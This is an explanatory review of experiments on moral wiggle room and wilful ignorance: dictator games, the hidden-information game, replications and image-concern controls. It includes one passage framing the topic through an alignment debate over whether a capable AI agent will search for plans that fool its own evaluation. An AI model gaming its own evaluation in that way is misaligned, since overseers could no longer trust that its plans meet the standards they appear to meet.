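# Moral wiggle room, strategic ignorance and excuse-seeking: do people exploit their own moral judgment?

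## What is moral wiggle room, and when would using it count as exploiting one's own judgment?

Moral wiggle room is any feature of a situation that lets someone act selfishly without having to see the act as selfish. Economists have studied it since the 2000s, mostly with small games played for real money, and marketing researchers have found similar behavior among shoppers.

A shopper thinks it wrong to buy clothes that children have sewn, and would put a shirt back if she read on the label that children had sewn it. The label gives only the fabric and the washing temperature. She could find out more in a few minutes on her phone, but she doesn't look. She buys the shirt and goes home with a clear conscience. According to *The ugly consumer*, an Ohio State University news release on ethical shopping, the marketing professor Julie Irwin had similarly found in earlier research that consumers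 will consider ethical information if it is on the packaging, but won't search a website or ask a salesperson to get it.

The shopper may care less about child labour than she tells people, or the question may never have crossed her mind. She may mind only if a friend asks where the shirt came from. Or she may have half suspected the answer and avoided finding out because knowing would have stopped her from buying the shirt. Only in this last case has she exploited her own judgment, and most of the difficulty in this subject is telling that case apart from the others.

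### The dictator game and what it seemed to show

The experiments on wiggle room grew out of the dictator game, a simpler experiment in which one person decides how to split a sum of money with an anonymous other. The receiver must accept the split and cannot retaliate, and the two play only once. A dictator who cares only about money should therefore keep everything, but most give some away. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, put the average gift in earlier studies at 20 to 30 per cent of the sum.

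Many economists concluded that people care about what others end up with, and built this into their models. In the model of Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), for instance, a person dislikes unequal outcomes, including those that favour her. Such models define preferences only over final amounts, so it makes no difference who knows about the split or what else the dictator could have done.

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, varied whether dictators could take money from the other player, and how much. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5. When dictators could only give, 17 of 24 (71%) gave something. When they could also take $1, 16 of 46 (35%) gave. When they could take up to $5, 5 of 50 (10%) gave.

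Someone who cares only about the final amounts has no reason to behave like this. If she gave up a dollar she could have kept, she preferred the more equal split, and a new option to make the split less equal should not change her choice. List suggested, speculatively by his own account, that people take the available options as clues to what others expect of them. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice when dictators can only give, but it looks rather restrained when they can also take. Even so, some dictators in every version stopped short of the greediest option, so the result does not show that everyone is an egoist.

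The effect has held up, though its size varies. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, found that the share of givers among students in Brno fell from 64% to 42% when taking became possible. With 71 dictators, that result narrowly misses the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.057). When receivers could choose whether to enter the game, the share fell less, from 50% to 43%, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two drops, so the gap between them may be noise. Christoph Engel's large 2011 meta-study had reported no significant effect of taking options. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of reproductions, Zhang and Ortmann rechecked that study in 2014 and found a significant fall in giving.

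None of this amounts to self-deception. A dictator who gives less because she seems to be under less of an obligation may be right about her obligation.

### Excuses, ignorance and two kinds of image

Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced the term in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). They ran a two-option dictator game in which some participants could leave the link between their choice and its outcome uncertain, either to themselves or to the receiver. These participants behaved less generously than those who faced a transparent choice. The experimenters concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others".

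People can be motivated by social image, which is how moral they appear to others, and by self-image, which is how moral they appear to themselves. Grossman and van der Weele (2013) model both motives with the same mathematics in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*. In their model, a person cares what an observer infers about her from her choices. The observer may be another person, an imagined spectator in her own head, or her later self, who can no longer inspect her motives and has to infer them from what she did.

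Wilful ignorance means not acquiring easily available information about how one's act affects others. Economists also call it strategic ignorance when it serves as an excuse. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review of nearly two decades of experiments, Grossman and Hua (2025) prefer to define it more narrowly, as the deliberate avoidance of morally relevant information. Unlike the broader definition, theirs excludes a shopper who forgot to check.

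An excuse is a reason that makes a selfish act look acceptable, but that the person would not accept if she had nothing to gain. A shopper who thinks "For all I know, the factory treats its workers well" is making an excuse if she would not accept the same reason where she has nothing to gain, for example from a retailer who ordered ten thousand shirts without asking about working conditions. In the meta-analysis *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues write that people sometimes avoid information "as an excuse to be selfish". Experimenters can observe the avoidance directly, but not the motive.

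### Four conditions for a self-exploiting judgment

The motive matters to a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Some alignment researchers hold that a capable agent will search for plans that fool its own evaluation. Others answer that an agent which cares about real outcomes will do no such thing. Human behaviour is relevant evidence only where people actually exploit their own judgment, and for that four conditions have to hold:

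1. The person has a standard by which she judges her own acts.
2. The plan passes only because something is wrong with the judging: she lacks a relevant fact, or she has bent the way she weighs the facts or the rules.
3. She chooses the plan because it passes in that way.
4. She would not endorse the pass if she saw how it came about.

A person exploits her own moral judgment only if she evades a standard she holds herself. The standard need not be high, but a shopper who sees nothing wrong with child labour has no judgment to evade, whatever others think of her.

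*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) illustrates how moral judgment can go wrong with a frequent flyer who accepts that one ought not to cause unnecessary greenhouse gas emissions. He avoids the emissions figures for his own flights, but he likes to hear that planes are getting more efficient and that other sources are much worse. In this way he manages his beliefs about the effects of his flying. He could instead manage his beliefs about what the norm demands, by persuading himself that a more lenient rule applies or that nobody else follows the strict one.

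Spiekermann also reports a competing interpretation, from his work with Arne Weiss, in which much apparent wriggling involves no faulty judgment. Some people may think the norm of fairness binds them only when they know what their act will do. By that standard, acting selfishly under uncertainty is permissible, so a person who stays uncertain and keeps the money has judged correctly. The opposing view is that people have what Spiekermann calls an obligation of inquiry, meaning they ought to get a fact if it is easy to get and would help them act better. Whether a person is exploiting her own judgment therefore depends on whether her own standard includes a duty to look, which experiments on people's choices seldom measure.

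It is harder still to establish that the person chose the plan *because* of the faulty pass. One approach is to vary whether the information would increase her moral obligation and see whether she still avoids it. Grossman and Hua note that people often seek information out when it does not increase their obligation, which is hard to explain if they avoid it out of laziness or a general dislike of facts. People also occasionally admit the motive. In a passage quoted by Grossman and van der Weele, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that he had made no enquiries about the extermination camps, "for I did not want to know what was happening there". He added that he feared discovering something that might have turned him from his course. However, he wrote this after the Nuremberg trials, when he had strong reason to admit to deliberate ignorance rather than knowledge.

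The requirement that the person would not endorse the pass excludes harmless cases. A teacher who covers the names on exam papers before marking them chooses ignorance because of its effect on her judgment, and she would happily explain this to anyone. Grossman and Hua mention experiments in which a few people avoided learning the payoffs to commit themselves to the generous option. They too would stand by their ignorance if someone pointed it out. The shopper who half suspected the truth would not, or would at least feel caught. If she said instead that she never checks labels and sees no reason to, then either her standard was weaker than it seemed or she accepts the pass.

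### Plain selfishness, inattention and fooling other people

A plainly selfish person also doesn't look up how the workers live, but that is because the answer would not change what she buys. Grossman and van der Weele include such people in their model as a fixed share of the population, citing studies that usually put them at between a fifth and a third. Their ignorance is not evidence that they exploit their own judgment. The same is true of the behaviour of someone who knows that her choice is wrong, makes it anyway and thinks worse of herself, since her judgment worked and she overrode it.

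Reczek, Irwin and Zane (2022) write in *Good Intentions*, an overview for marketing readers, that the consumers who care most about an ethical issue are especially likely to avoid information about it. They explain that these consumers have the hardest time coping with bad news. If they are right, indifference cannot fully explain why shoppers avoid such information. But this doesn't show that the avoidance serves as an excuse. A person may avoid a painful fact because it is painful, and would then avoid it even if she had nothing to buy.

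Inattention and avoidance look the same in the data. A participant who clicks through a screen without noticing that she could learn the other person's payoff ends up as ignorant as one who noticed and declined. Grossman and Hua think that inattention, limited working memory and short-sighted reasoning may account for a sizable portion of the ignorance in these experiments.

Cases in which a person fools only others need more careful treatment, because the person may be working hard to protect an image. Dana, Cain and Dawes gave 40 dictators $10 to divide and then, before the receivers had heard about the game, offered each dictator $9 to leave it. The receiver would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Eleven of the 40 accepted. Money alone doesn't explain this, since a selfish dictator could have kept $10 and a generous one could have kept $9 and given $1. In a second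 study the experimenters added a private version, in which receivers never learned where any money came from, and only one dictator left. If dictators left to soothe their own consciences, more should have left in the private version too. Those who left in the first study seem to have given up a dollar to be free of the receiver's expectations.

Spiekermann describes a similar case from a study by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner with 701 members of the public, run through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Dictators had either 1,000 or 3,000 euros to divide. Of those with 3,000, 7.6% gave exactly 500 euros when the receiver would not learn how much there had been, compared with 2.6% when the receiver would. Giving 500 euros looks fair to a receiver who doesn't know that the dictator had 3,000 rather than 1,000. The dictators knew how much they had, so however they judged themselves,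 they had not misled themselves about the sum.

The audience is less obvious in experiments where people decline to learn what their choice does to someone else. Grossman and van der Weele point out that participants were anonymous and nobody saw whether the decider had chosen to be ignorant, which is why several researchers have proposed self-image as the motive. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Dana, Cain and Dawes suspect that concern for appearances is largely automatic and that people cannot simply turn it off when nobody is watching.

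### Taking an excuse and searching for one

Even someone who meets all four conditions may have done very little. The shopper was already ignorant when she picked up the shirt, and she only had to stay that way. In the standard laboratory game, too, a participant stays ignorant unless she clicks to find out. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment, published by Grossman in 2014, that varied this default. Ignorance was most common when it was the default, much less common when participants had to choose between knowing and not knowing, and rarer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. They also cite work in which many people stayed ignorant even when that required an active choice. Still, the experiment suggests that many people who use a readily available excuse will not do much to obtain one.

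Some people will pay for an excuse. Grossman and van der Weele found that a few participants gave up money to remain ignorant, and the dictators who left the game for $9 gave up a dollar to do so. Paying is good evidence that a person wants an excuse, but weaker evidence that she searches for one, because in both experiments the researchers came up with the excuse and offered it to her at a price.

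Searching means that the person finds or builds the excuse. Spiekermann's air traveller does so if he goes looking for articles about efficient engines. Grossman and van der Weele cite a more extreme case. Executives of the energy company Enron told its lawyers not to inquire into its accounting practices, and later argued at trial that their ignorance should clear them. They planned this excuse well before they needed it. But as far as the record goes, it was meant for a jury, and nothing in the case establishes that the executives had also fooled themselves.

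## What did the hidden-information experiment find, and has it held up?

Most laboratory evidence on wilful ignorance comes from one version of the two-option dictator game that Dana, Weber and Kuang ran in 2007. The decider knows what she will earn from each option but has to click a button to learn what the other person will earn. Economists call this version the hidden-information game or the moral wiggle room game.

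### The game and its two payoff tables

Option A always pays the decider $6 and option B always pays her $5. The other person's payoff depends on which of two equally likely payoff tables applies.

| Option | Decider gets | Other person gets in the conflicting state | Other person gets in the aligned state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the conflicting state, option A pays the decider one dollar more than option B but pays the other person four dollars less. In the aligned state, A is better for both of them. She can find out which state she is in with one free click. If she doesn't click, she sees only her own payoffs.

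Dana, Weber and Kuang also showed 19 deciders the conflicting table in full to see how people choose when they cannot avoid the facts. Fourteen of them (74%) chose B.

Suppose these 14 really did prefer $5 each to $6 for themselves and $1 for the other person. In the hidden version, such a person can click, then choose B in the conflicting state, which gives $5 each, and A in the aligned state, which gives her $6 and the other person $5. If she takes A without clicking, she gets the same result in the aligned state, but in the conflicting state she gets the $6 and $1 split that she likes less. Clicking is free, so she does better to click. Spiekermann points out that a decider who cared only about how the money ends up would always reveal the information. Wholly selfish deciders have no reason to care either way, so about three quarters of deciders, or more, should have clicked.

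In fact, 18 of the 32 deciders looked. The other 14 (44%) chose without looking, and 12 of those took the $6. With groups this small, the shortfall in looking could be due to chance, so people's choices are stronger evidence. Sixteen deciders were in the conflicting state. All eight who didn't look took the $6, as did two of the eight who looked. In total, 10 of the 16 (63%) left the other person with $1, compared with 5 of 19 (26%) when the table was in full view.

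Once a decider is ignorant, taking the $6 is sensible. The other person gets $3 on average whichever option she picks, so B would cost her a dollar without raising his expected payoff. If she does anything wrong, it is choosing not to press the button.

The comparison includes 35 people and has a p-value of 0.044. If just one of the ten selfish deciders had chosen B, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold.

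### Two deciders, and a computer that may cut in

Dana, Weber and Kuang also tested two excuses that were available even when deciders had full information. In one treatment, two deciders each chose between an unfair split, which paid them $6 each and a third person $1, and a fair split, which paid all three $5. The unfair split took effect only if both chose it, so either decider could guarantee the fair one.

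When two people shared the choice, each was much more likely to choose the unfair split than a single decider was, according to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on an economics blog. Sharing the choice should make no difference to a decider who cares about the third person, because her vote matters only when the other decider has voted for the unfair split, and then she settles the matter alone. The post's explanation is that people show what they really want only when nobody can single them out for condemnation.

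Some of the extra selfish votes could instead come from reluctance to be generous with somebody else's money. Unlike a lone decider, a decider who insists on the fair split also takes a dollar from a fellow decider, who may not want to give it up. Later work does point to shared responsibility, however. *Partners in Crime* (Behnk, Hao and Reuben, 2017) found that pairs of people sending messages to a receiver behaved more antisocially than single senders did. Senders with a partner thought antisocial behaviour more acceptable and felt less guilty about it, provided that the partner took an active part.

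The other treatment added a timer. If the decider had not chosen between $6/$1 and $5/$5 when the time ran out, a computer picked one of the two with equal probability. The receiver could not tell whether the person or the computer had decided. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room*, a later study by van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues (2010), gives the numbers. Seven of the 29 deciders (24%) let the time run out, although they had enough time to choose. Of the 22 who did choose, 12 (55%) took the unfair split. Unfair outcomes rose from 26% in the ordinary game to 59%. Chance raised that figure slightly, because the computer must have picked the unfair split in five of its seven turns.

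Of the two groups behind this rise, the 12 who took the $6 in time knew exactly what they had done, and only the receiver was in doubt. Any gain from that doubt was in how they appeared to the receiver. The seven who waited had no reason to do so if they were selfish and worried only about the receiver, who couldn't identify them anyway, because waiting gave up half their chance of the extra dollar. Waiting makes sense for someone who would like the $6 but minds having chosen it herself. It also fits someone who could not make up her mind, and seven people are too few to tell which was more common.

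### Repeating the experiment

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that the button might explain the result. Clicking takes a little effort and delays the decider's payment. People also tend to judge harm through inaction more mildly than equal harm through action (omission bias), so a decider might feel that she does nothing wrong by not clicking.

Larson and Capra replaced the screen with paper folders. A decider had to open one folder to learn the payoffs or another, labelled "do not reveal", to stay ignorant. Either choice required an action and took the same time and effort. The decider then picked an envelope of cash for option A or B, kept her own share and dropped the rest into a box. The procedure was double-blind, so neither the receivers nor the experimenters could tell who had chosen what.

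Even so, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. In the conflicting state, only 22% of deciders who could stay ignorant chose the fair option, compared with 78% of those shown the payoffs. The experiment had only 54 students, half of them receivers, and the published percentages are consistent with nine deciders in each of the two groups. If the groups were that size, the reported p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.057. The replication's main contribution is its design, which shows that the effort of clicking cannot fully explain why people stay ignorant.

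One detail differed from the original. Of the deciders who looked and found a conflict, 60% took the $6 anyway, compared with 25% in 2007. These figures probably represent three people out of five and two out of eight, and Larson and Capra report that the difference is not significant. They suggest that a decider who has looked can still feel less guilty if the receiver doesn't know that she looked. They also asked the receivers why a decider might stay ignorant, and one answered "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person". The receivers could easily imagine this motive, but they were guessing about other people.

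A much larger replication, *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022), came from a graduate class in experimental economics. It ran the game with 222 undergraduates in Pittsburgh and obtained usable choices from 213. The recipient was a local children's hospital instead of another student. Each participant chose once with the conflicting table in view, once with the aligned table in view, and once with the payoffs hidden behind a button. The original experiment compared different people, but here the same people chose under both conditions, so a difference between groups cannot explain the result.

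The share who chose selfishly rose from 17% with the conflicting table in view to 55% among those whose hidden table turned out to be the conflicting one. That gap of 38 percentage points is almost the same as the 36 in the original study. Ahumada and colleagues also drew 1,000 random samples from their data, each the size of the original study, and got an average p-value of 0.08. An experiment with only 35 people would often miss a real effect, so Dana, Weber and Kuang were somewhat lucky to detect it.

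The table gives the share of selfish choices in the conflicting state.

| Study | Deciders | Selfish with payoffs in view | Selfish with payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 51 | 26% | 63% |
| Larson and Capra | 27 | 22% | 78% |
| Ahumada and colleagues | 213 | 17% | 55% |

The Pittsburgh study also has weaknesses. The game came at the end of sessions on other kinds of excuse, and only two randomly selected participants per session had one of their decisions carried out. People give up little by being generous when their choice probably won't count, which may be one reason why so few were selfish when they could see the payoffs. Another, Ahumada and colleagues suggest, is that taking $4 from a children's hospital may feel worse than taking it from a student. Neither point explains why the same people became so much more selfish when they had to press a button to see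 the hidden payoffs.

### The size of the effect across studies

Vu and colleagues pooled 56 treatment effects from variations of the hidden-information design, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it.

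In the pooled studies, the avoidance rate is close to the original 44%, but the loss of altruism is less than half as large as in the original experiment. Small studies that reach significance often have inflated effect sizes, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the large Pittsburgh study found a gap as big as the original. The pooled studies also differ a good deal in their games, payoffs and participants, which probably dilutes an effect that is strong in the original set-up.

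The two averages also give a rough estimate of how many avoiders would have been generous had they been informed. The estimate assumes that the people who looked chose as they would have if the experimenters had told them, and that everyone who did not look chose selfishly. The 15.6-point fall then comes entirely from the 40% who avoided the information, so about two in five of them would otherwise have been generous, and the other three in five would have taken the money anyway. The generous share would be higher if some avoiders chose the generous option without looking.

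Feiler (2007), in the Caltech doctoral thesis *Behavioral Biases in Information Acquisition*, reached a similar view from her own experiments. People who avoided the information and then chose selfishly would generally have made the same choice with full knowledge. But some people who chose fairly when they knew the payoffs also avoided learning them when they could, and these were the only avoiders whose behaviour changed because they lacked the information. The share of people who avoid the information is therefore a poor measure of how many use ignorance to escape their own standards.

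### What moves the rate of ignorance

Grossman and Hua obtained the ignorance rate for 14 published studies that used the game. It ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%. More than a third of participants stayed ignorant in 11 of the 14 studies, and overall 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) chose without looking. The original figure was therefore typical, but the rate varies too widely for a single number to describe how often people avoid such facts.

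Part of the variation follows incentives, as an economist would expect. Fewer people avoid the information when it is cheaper to get or when fairness costs less. Time pressure makes avoidance more common. Feiler told deciders how likely it was that their interests matched the recipient's, and they avoided the information more often when they were unlikely to harm the recipient.

With the payoffs of the original game, the average harm from not looking depends on *p*, the probability of the conflicting state. A decider who looks and then acts generously always leaves the other person with $5. One who takes the $6 without looking leaves the other person with $5 − 4*p* on average, a loss of $2 when *p* is one half and 40 cents when *p* is one tenth. Someone who thinks 40 cents is too little to bother about may be weighing the harm honestly. But looking is free, so someone who minds even a small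 harm should still look. The pattern fits people who will accept a small risk to somebody else in exchange for not having to know, but it also fits people who find a click slightly tiresome.

Other influences are harder to explain. In Grossman's 2014 experiment on defaults, ignorance became much rarer once participants had to choose it. This seems to conflict with Larson and Capra's experiment, in which deciders had to open a folder to stay ignorant and most did. Screen layout can matter too. In a 2025 experiment by Grossman, Hua, Jo Thori Lind and Karine Nyborg, participants were much less likely to stay ignorant if they decided about the information and the money on separate screens rather than on the same one. However, two versions of Grossman's earlier experiment differed in the same way and had nearly identical rates of ignorance.

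In another study, Hua found that asking participants what they believed about others greatly reduced ignorance. The reason is unclear. Small changes in wording had disproportionately large effects in pilot studies. By contrast, labelling the situation as corruption or prompting people to feel empathy had no effect on avoidance. Who the other person is can also matter. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024), cited by Grossman and Hua, found that ignorance allowed people to be more selfish towards supporters of their own party, especially among Republicans.

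The effect of a separate screen, like the effect of defaults, suggests that many people won't work hard to stay ignorant. A less innocent explanation is that people give up their ignorance because it no longer works as an excuse. With a separate screen, they can't say "I just went ahead", only "I decided not to look", which is much worse.

### Where people did not take the excuse

The clearest null result concerns reciprocity. Van der Weele and colleagues objected that a dictator knows nothing about the stranger she is paired with, whereas people ordinarily respond to how others have treated them. They therefore ran two reciprocity games in which the computer might cut in, with 256 participants in Frankfurt.

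In the trust game, both players start with 20 units of money. The first mover can send 10 or 20 units to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever she sends. The second mover can then return enough to leave both with equal amounts, or keep everything. If the first mover sent all 20, for example, the second can leave both with 40 units, or keep 80 and leave her with nothing. In the other game, which economists call the moonlighting game, the first mover can instead take money from the second, who can then pay to punish her.

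Half of the second movers chose in the ordinary way. The other half were told that a computer would decide for them if they had not chosen by a random moment within ten seconds. In practice it never cut in before 3.2 seconds. The first mover would never learn who had decided. This excuse had more than doubled unfair outcomes in the dictator game, but it made no detectable difference in either reciprocity game, where tests of second movers' behaviour gave p-values between 0.42 and 0.85. The computer made only 2 of 256 decisions, whereas nearly a quarter of deciders had let it cut in during the original experiment.

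With 64 second movers in each condition, the study could have missed a small effect, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as in the dictator game. Van der Weele and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is a more stable disposition than generosity towards strangers. They tested only the timer, however, and a second mover who could avoid learning how his choice would affect the first might behave differently. The punishment game is also an odd choice for studying moral excuses, because a person who decides not to punish may not feel he needs one.

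An earlier experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. Participants first decided whether to share $2 with a partner, who then became a dictator with the option of leaving the game. Partners who had received a share seemed less likely to leave, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Grossman and Hua report further null effects that nobody has yet explained, including a Norwegian study of charitable giving by Lind, Nyborg and Pauls (2019), another study of donations, and one set in a relationship of trust. The charity setting alone can't explain them, since participants in Pittsburgh used the excuse when the recipient was a children's hospital, and other replications with charities have succeeded. Norway doesn't look like a special case on present evidence either. Lind and Nyborg also worked on the 2025 comparison of screens, which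 Grossman and Hua count as a successful replication.

Feiler's work on donations suggests that information can affect charitable giving even when people don't reveal it with a single button. She let participants read as much as they liked of a charity's description before deciding how much to give, and those who read more gave more. Because people may simply read more about causes they already support, she ran a further experiment that required participants to read descriptions of different lengths. Longer descriptions led to larger donations. Someone who stops reading early may therefore give less, whether or not that is why she stops.

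### Outside the laboratory

Feiler argues that a laboratory is the best place to study this behaviour because an observer in the street can't tell whether a passer-by crossed the road to avoid a beggar or for some other reason, even by asking him. She also expects avoidance to be more common in daily life than in experiments, because ordinary situations give people far more ways to explain why they did not find out.

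The second claim is less secure than the first. Daily life does offer more excuses, but the standard game also has features that favour ignorance. The other person is an anonymous stranger, the decision happens once, and doing nothing leaves the decider uninformed. The Frankfurt results suggest people may use excuses less when dealing with somebody who has treated them well or badly. The laboratory rate could be too low for some situations and too high for others.

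Field studies nonetheless suggest that the behaviour is not limited to students playing for a few dollars. Grossman and Hua cite Freddi (2021) on whether people avoided morally relevant information during the refugee crisis, and D'Adda, Gao and colleagues (2018) on information avoidance and heavy use of air conditioning. Knutsson, Martinsson and Wollbrant (2013) used a natural field experiment on recycling to study whether people avoid opportunities to donate. According to Grossman and Hua, Epperson and Gerster (2024) show that wilful ignorance hinders moral behaviour in a field setting, and that there are limits to what providing information can achieve.

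In settings like these, it is harder to tell what people who avoid information would have done if they had it. A household that ignores its electricity use may be trying to avoid guilt, or it may have no intention of turning down the air conditioning however much electricity it uses. The hidden-information game addresses this by giving a comparison group the facts and observing their choices. A comparable group is difficult to construct where people have settled habits and strong tastes.

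Droz, Buechel and colleagues (2025) asked whether eating meat causes people to avoid information about its harms. The results were mixed, and Grossman and Hua cite the study as an example of how much the conclusion can depend on the details of the design.

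## How much of the ignorance is chosen as an excuse?

More people stay ignorant in the hidden-information game than choose selfishly when they can see the payoffs. Researchers have often taken the difference between the two rates as a sign of excuse-making, reasoning that selfish deciders have no use for the information, so only the ignorance of the others needs explaining. If 67% of deciders avoid the information and 33% are openly selfish, the remaining 34% would have been generous had they looked, and they presumably didn't look because they would then have given up a dollar.

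Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, point out that this subtraction can err in both directions. It leaves out selfish deciders, who would take the money anyway but may still want an excuse because they feel better not knowing whether they have hurt anyone. It also counts generous deciders as excuse-makers if they take the $6 after failing to look out of laziness, confusion or inattention. They may be pleased to get the money with a clear conscience, but that isn't why they stayed ignorant.

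### A control in which nobody needs an excuse

Exley and Kessler ran six studies with 6,421 people. Five were on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and one was in a laboratory with 222 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. In every study, some participants played the ordinary game for their own money. Others saw the same payoff tables and the same three buttons (option A, option B, or reveal), but the decider's share went to another participant, so they chose between payoffs for two strangers and earned nothing from either option.

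A decider in the control won't receive any of the money she allocates, so she can't be selfish with it. If she wants to seem fair, to herself or to anyone else, she can click to see the payoffs and choose the fair option without giving up any money. Image concerns may lead her to look, but they give her no reason not to. Any ignorance in the control must therefore have another cause, and Exley and Kessler attribute only the extra ignorance in the ordinary game to image concerns.

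In Study 1, 67% of deciders avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and about 54% avoided it in the control. The 13-point difference is about 19% of the 67%, so on this estimate about four in five of the people who stayed ignorant would have done so even with nothing to excuse. The subtraction method would have put the image-driven share at 51%.

| Study | Avoid, own money at stake | Avoid, two strangers' money | Image-driven share of avoidance | Share implied by the subtraction method |
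|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online) | 67% | 54% | 19% | 51% |
| 2 (online) | 72% | 55% | 24% | 56% |
| 3 (online) | 65% | 51% | 22% | 51% |
| 4 (students, $6 stakes) | 62% | 41% | 34% | not measured |
| 5 (online) | 65% | 56% | 14% | 40% |
| 6 (online, $6 stakes) | 73% | 52% | 29% | 55% |

The image-driven share ranges from 14% to 34%. In most of the online studies the decider's larger payoff was 60 cents, and raising it to $6 in Study 6 did not remove the effect. The 9-point difference in Study 5 just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the student estimate is imprecise because the group was small. Exley and Kessler warn against reading much into the exact percentages. They are confident that some people avoid information because of image concerns, but fewer than the subtraction implies.

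The control also helps show how much of the lost generosity comes from excuses. In the conflicting state of Study 1, 33% of deciders playing for their own money chose option A when they could see the payoffs, and 56% did when the payoffs were hidden. In the control, option A gave one stranger 10 cents more and cost another stranger 40 cents. The share choosing it rose from 19% to 32% when the payoffs were hidden. Studies 2 and 3 had similar results. Roughly half of the increase in harmful choices therefore occurred even when the decider had nothing to gain.

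### Did people without money at stake pay less attention?

People who earn nothing from a choice may think about it less. If so, more of them would click through the control without looking, and the comparison would understate the role of excuses. In Study 5 Exley and Kessler therefore added a second control, in which the decider received both people's payoffs. She had no need of an excuse but had more money at stake than in the ordinary game. In this control 55% avoided the information, about the same as the 56% in the control with two strangers.

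In this version, a decider who takes option A without looking earns 90 cents on average, while one who looks and then picks the better option earns $1.05. More than half of the participants gave up an average of 15 cents by not looking, and they can't have done so to protect their consciences.

Exley and Kessler use a small model to show why two controls are better than one. A decider who is paying attention looks if *m* − *k* − *µ* is greater than zero. Here *m* is what the information is worth to her apart from her image, *k* is the trouble of getting it, and *µ* is the value of ignorance as an excuse, which is zero in both controls. People differ in *m*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose *m* lies below *x*. Suppose that a fraction *α* of deciders pay attention and that the rest avoid the information with probability *p*. The rates of avoidance are then:

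- in the ordinary game, (1 − *α*)*p* + *αF*(*k* + *µ*)
- in either control, (1 − *α*)*p* + *αF*(*k*)

The difference is *α*[*F*(*k* + *µ*) − *F*(*k*)], the share of people who stay ignorant only because ignorance gives them an excuse. Inattentive people don't affect the difference as long as they are equally common in both games.

If people pay more attention when they have more to earn, the control with two strangers contains too many inattentive people and gives too low an estimate, while the control in which the decider gets everything contains too few and gives too high an estimate. Both errors depend on inattentive people avoiding the information more often than attentive people, which is plausible because two of the three buttons skip it. In Study 5 the two estimates were 9 and 10 points, so differences in attention are unlikely to have distorted the result much. But Exley and Kessler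 tested the second control only in that study, which had the smallest image effect of the six.

### Awkward choices, defaults and short-sightedness

Some deciders may dislike having to choose between two people, or may not want to learn that the outcome they hoped for is impossible. To test this, Exley and Kessler reduced option A's larger payoff to 50 cents, so that both options paid the first person the same and the decider could choose whichever was better for the second. In the control, avoidance fell from 54% to 44% in Studies 2 and 3 combined. With the conflict gone, avoidance was also almost the same whether or not the decider's own money was involved. This supports the idea that the extra ignorance in the ordinary game comes from the conflict between the decider's gain and the stranger's, not simply from playing for oneself.

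Many people still didn't look at the payoffs, even when they had no conflict to avoid. Exley and Kessler suspected that this was because the screen let people choose option A or B without seeing them. In another version, participants first had to say whether they wanted to see the payoffs. Without a conflict, this cut ignorance from 47% to 25% among people playing for their own money and from 45% to 20% in the control. In the ordinary game, which has a conflict, it fell from 65% to 21%.

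Grossman (2014) had found a similar fall in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*. In his experiment on defaults, 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to remain ignorant. The loss of an excuse can't be the main reason for the fall in Exley and Kessler's results, because their forced choice cut ignorance by 25 points in a control where participants had nothing to excuse. Many participants probably hadn't considered whether to look.

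Excuses may still account for part of the effect. On the ordinary screen, 65% of people playing for their own money stayed ignorant when there was a conflict, compared with 47% when there was none. When people had to choose explicitly, 21% stayed ignorant with a conflict and 25% without, so ignorance was no longer more common when there was a conflict. The comparison is only suggestive, because Exley and Kessler ran the two versions in different studies more than a year apart.

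Even so, the participants were not indifferent to other people's payoffs. When Exley and Kessler told them the payoffs in the aligned state, 97% chose the option that was better for both people. They used the information when it was on the screen, but often didn't take the step needed to get it.

Short-sightedness may explain some of the ignorance. Moradi and Nesterov (2018), in *Moral Wiggle Room Reverted*, varied whether dictators could learn the recipient's payoffs before or after seeing which option was in their own interest. Dictators avoided the information more often when it was offered before, and they then acted more selfishly. If they wanted an excuse for a particular tempting choice, we would expect them to avoid the information more often after seeing that choice. Moradi and Nesterov conclude that limited attention explains their results better than self-image or defaults do.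 The result does not rule out excuses, though, because a person who foresees the temptation could still avoid the information early.

### The same people in different games

Exley and Kessler compared different groups, so they could not tell which individuals were making excuses. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) addressed this by having the same people play several games over about ten days. The study collected data from 878 participants on Mechanical Turk. In one game, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they chose between a fair and a more efficient split between two charities. In a third, also between two charities, one option was plainly better. Participants played each game once with all payoffs visible and once with some hidden.

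When their own money was at stake, 22.5% of participants stayed ignorant, compared with 20.4% when they chose between a fair and an efficient split. The difference was not statistically significant. In the game with a plainly better option, 13.5% stayed ignorant. By Exley and Kessler's method, only 9% of the ignorance in the first game would be due to image concerns.
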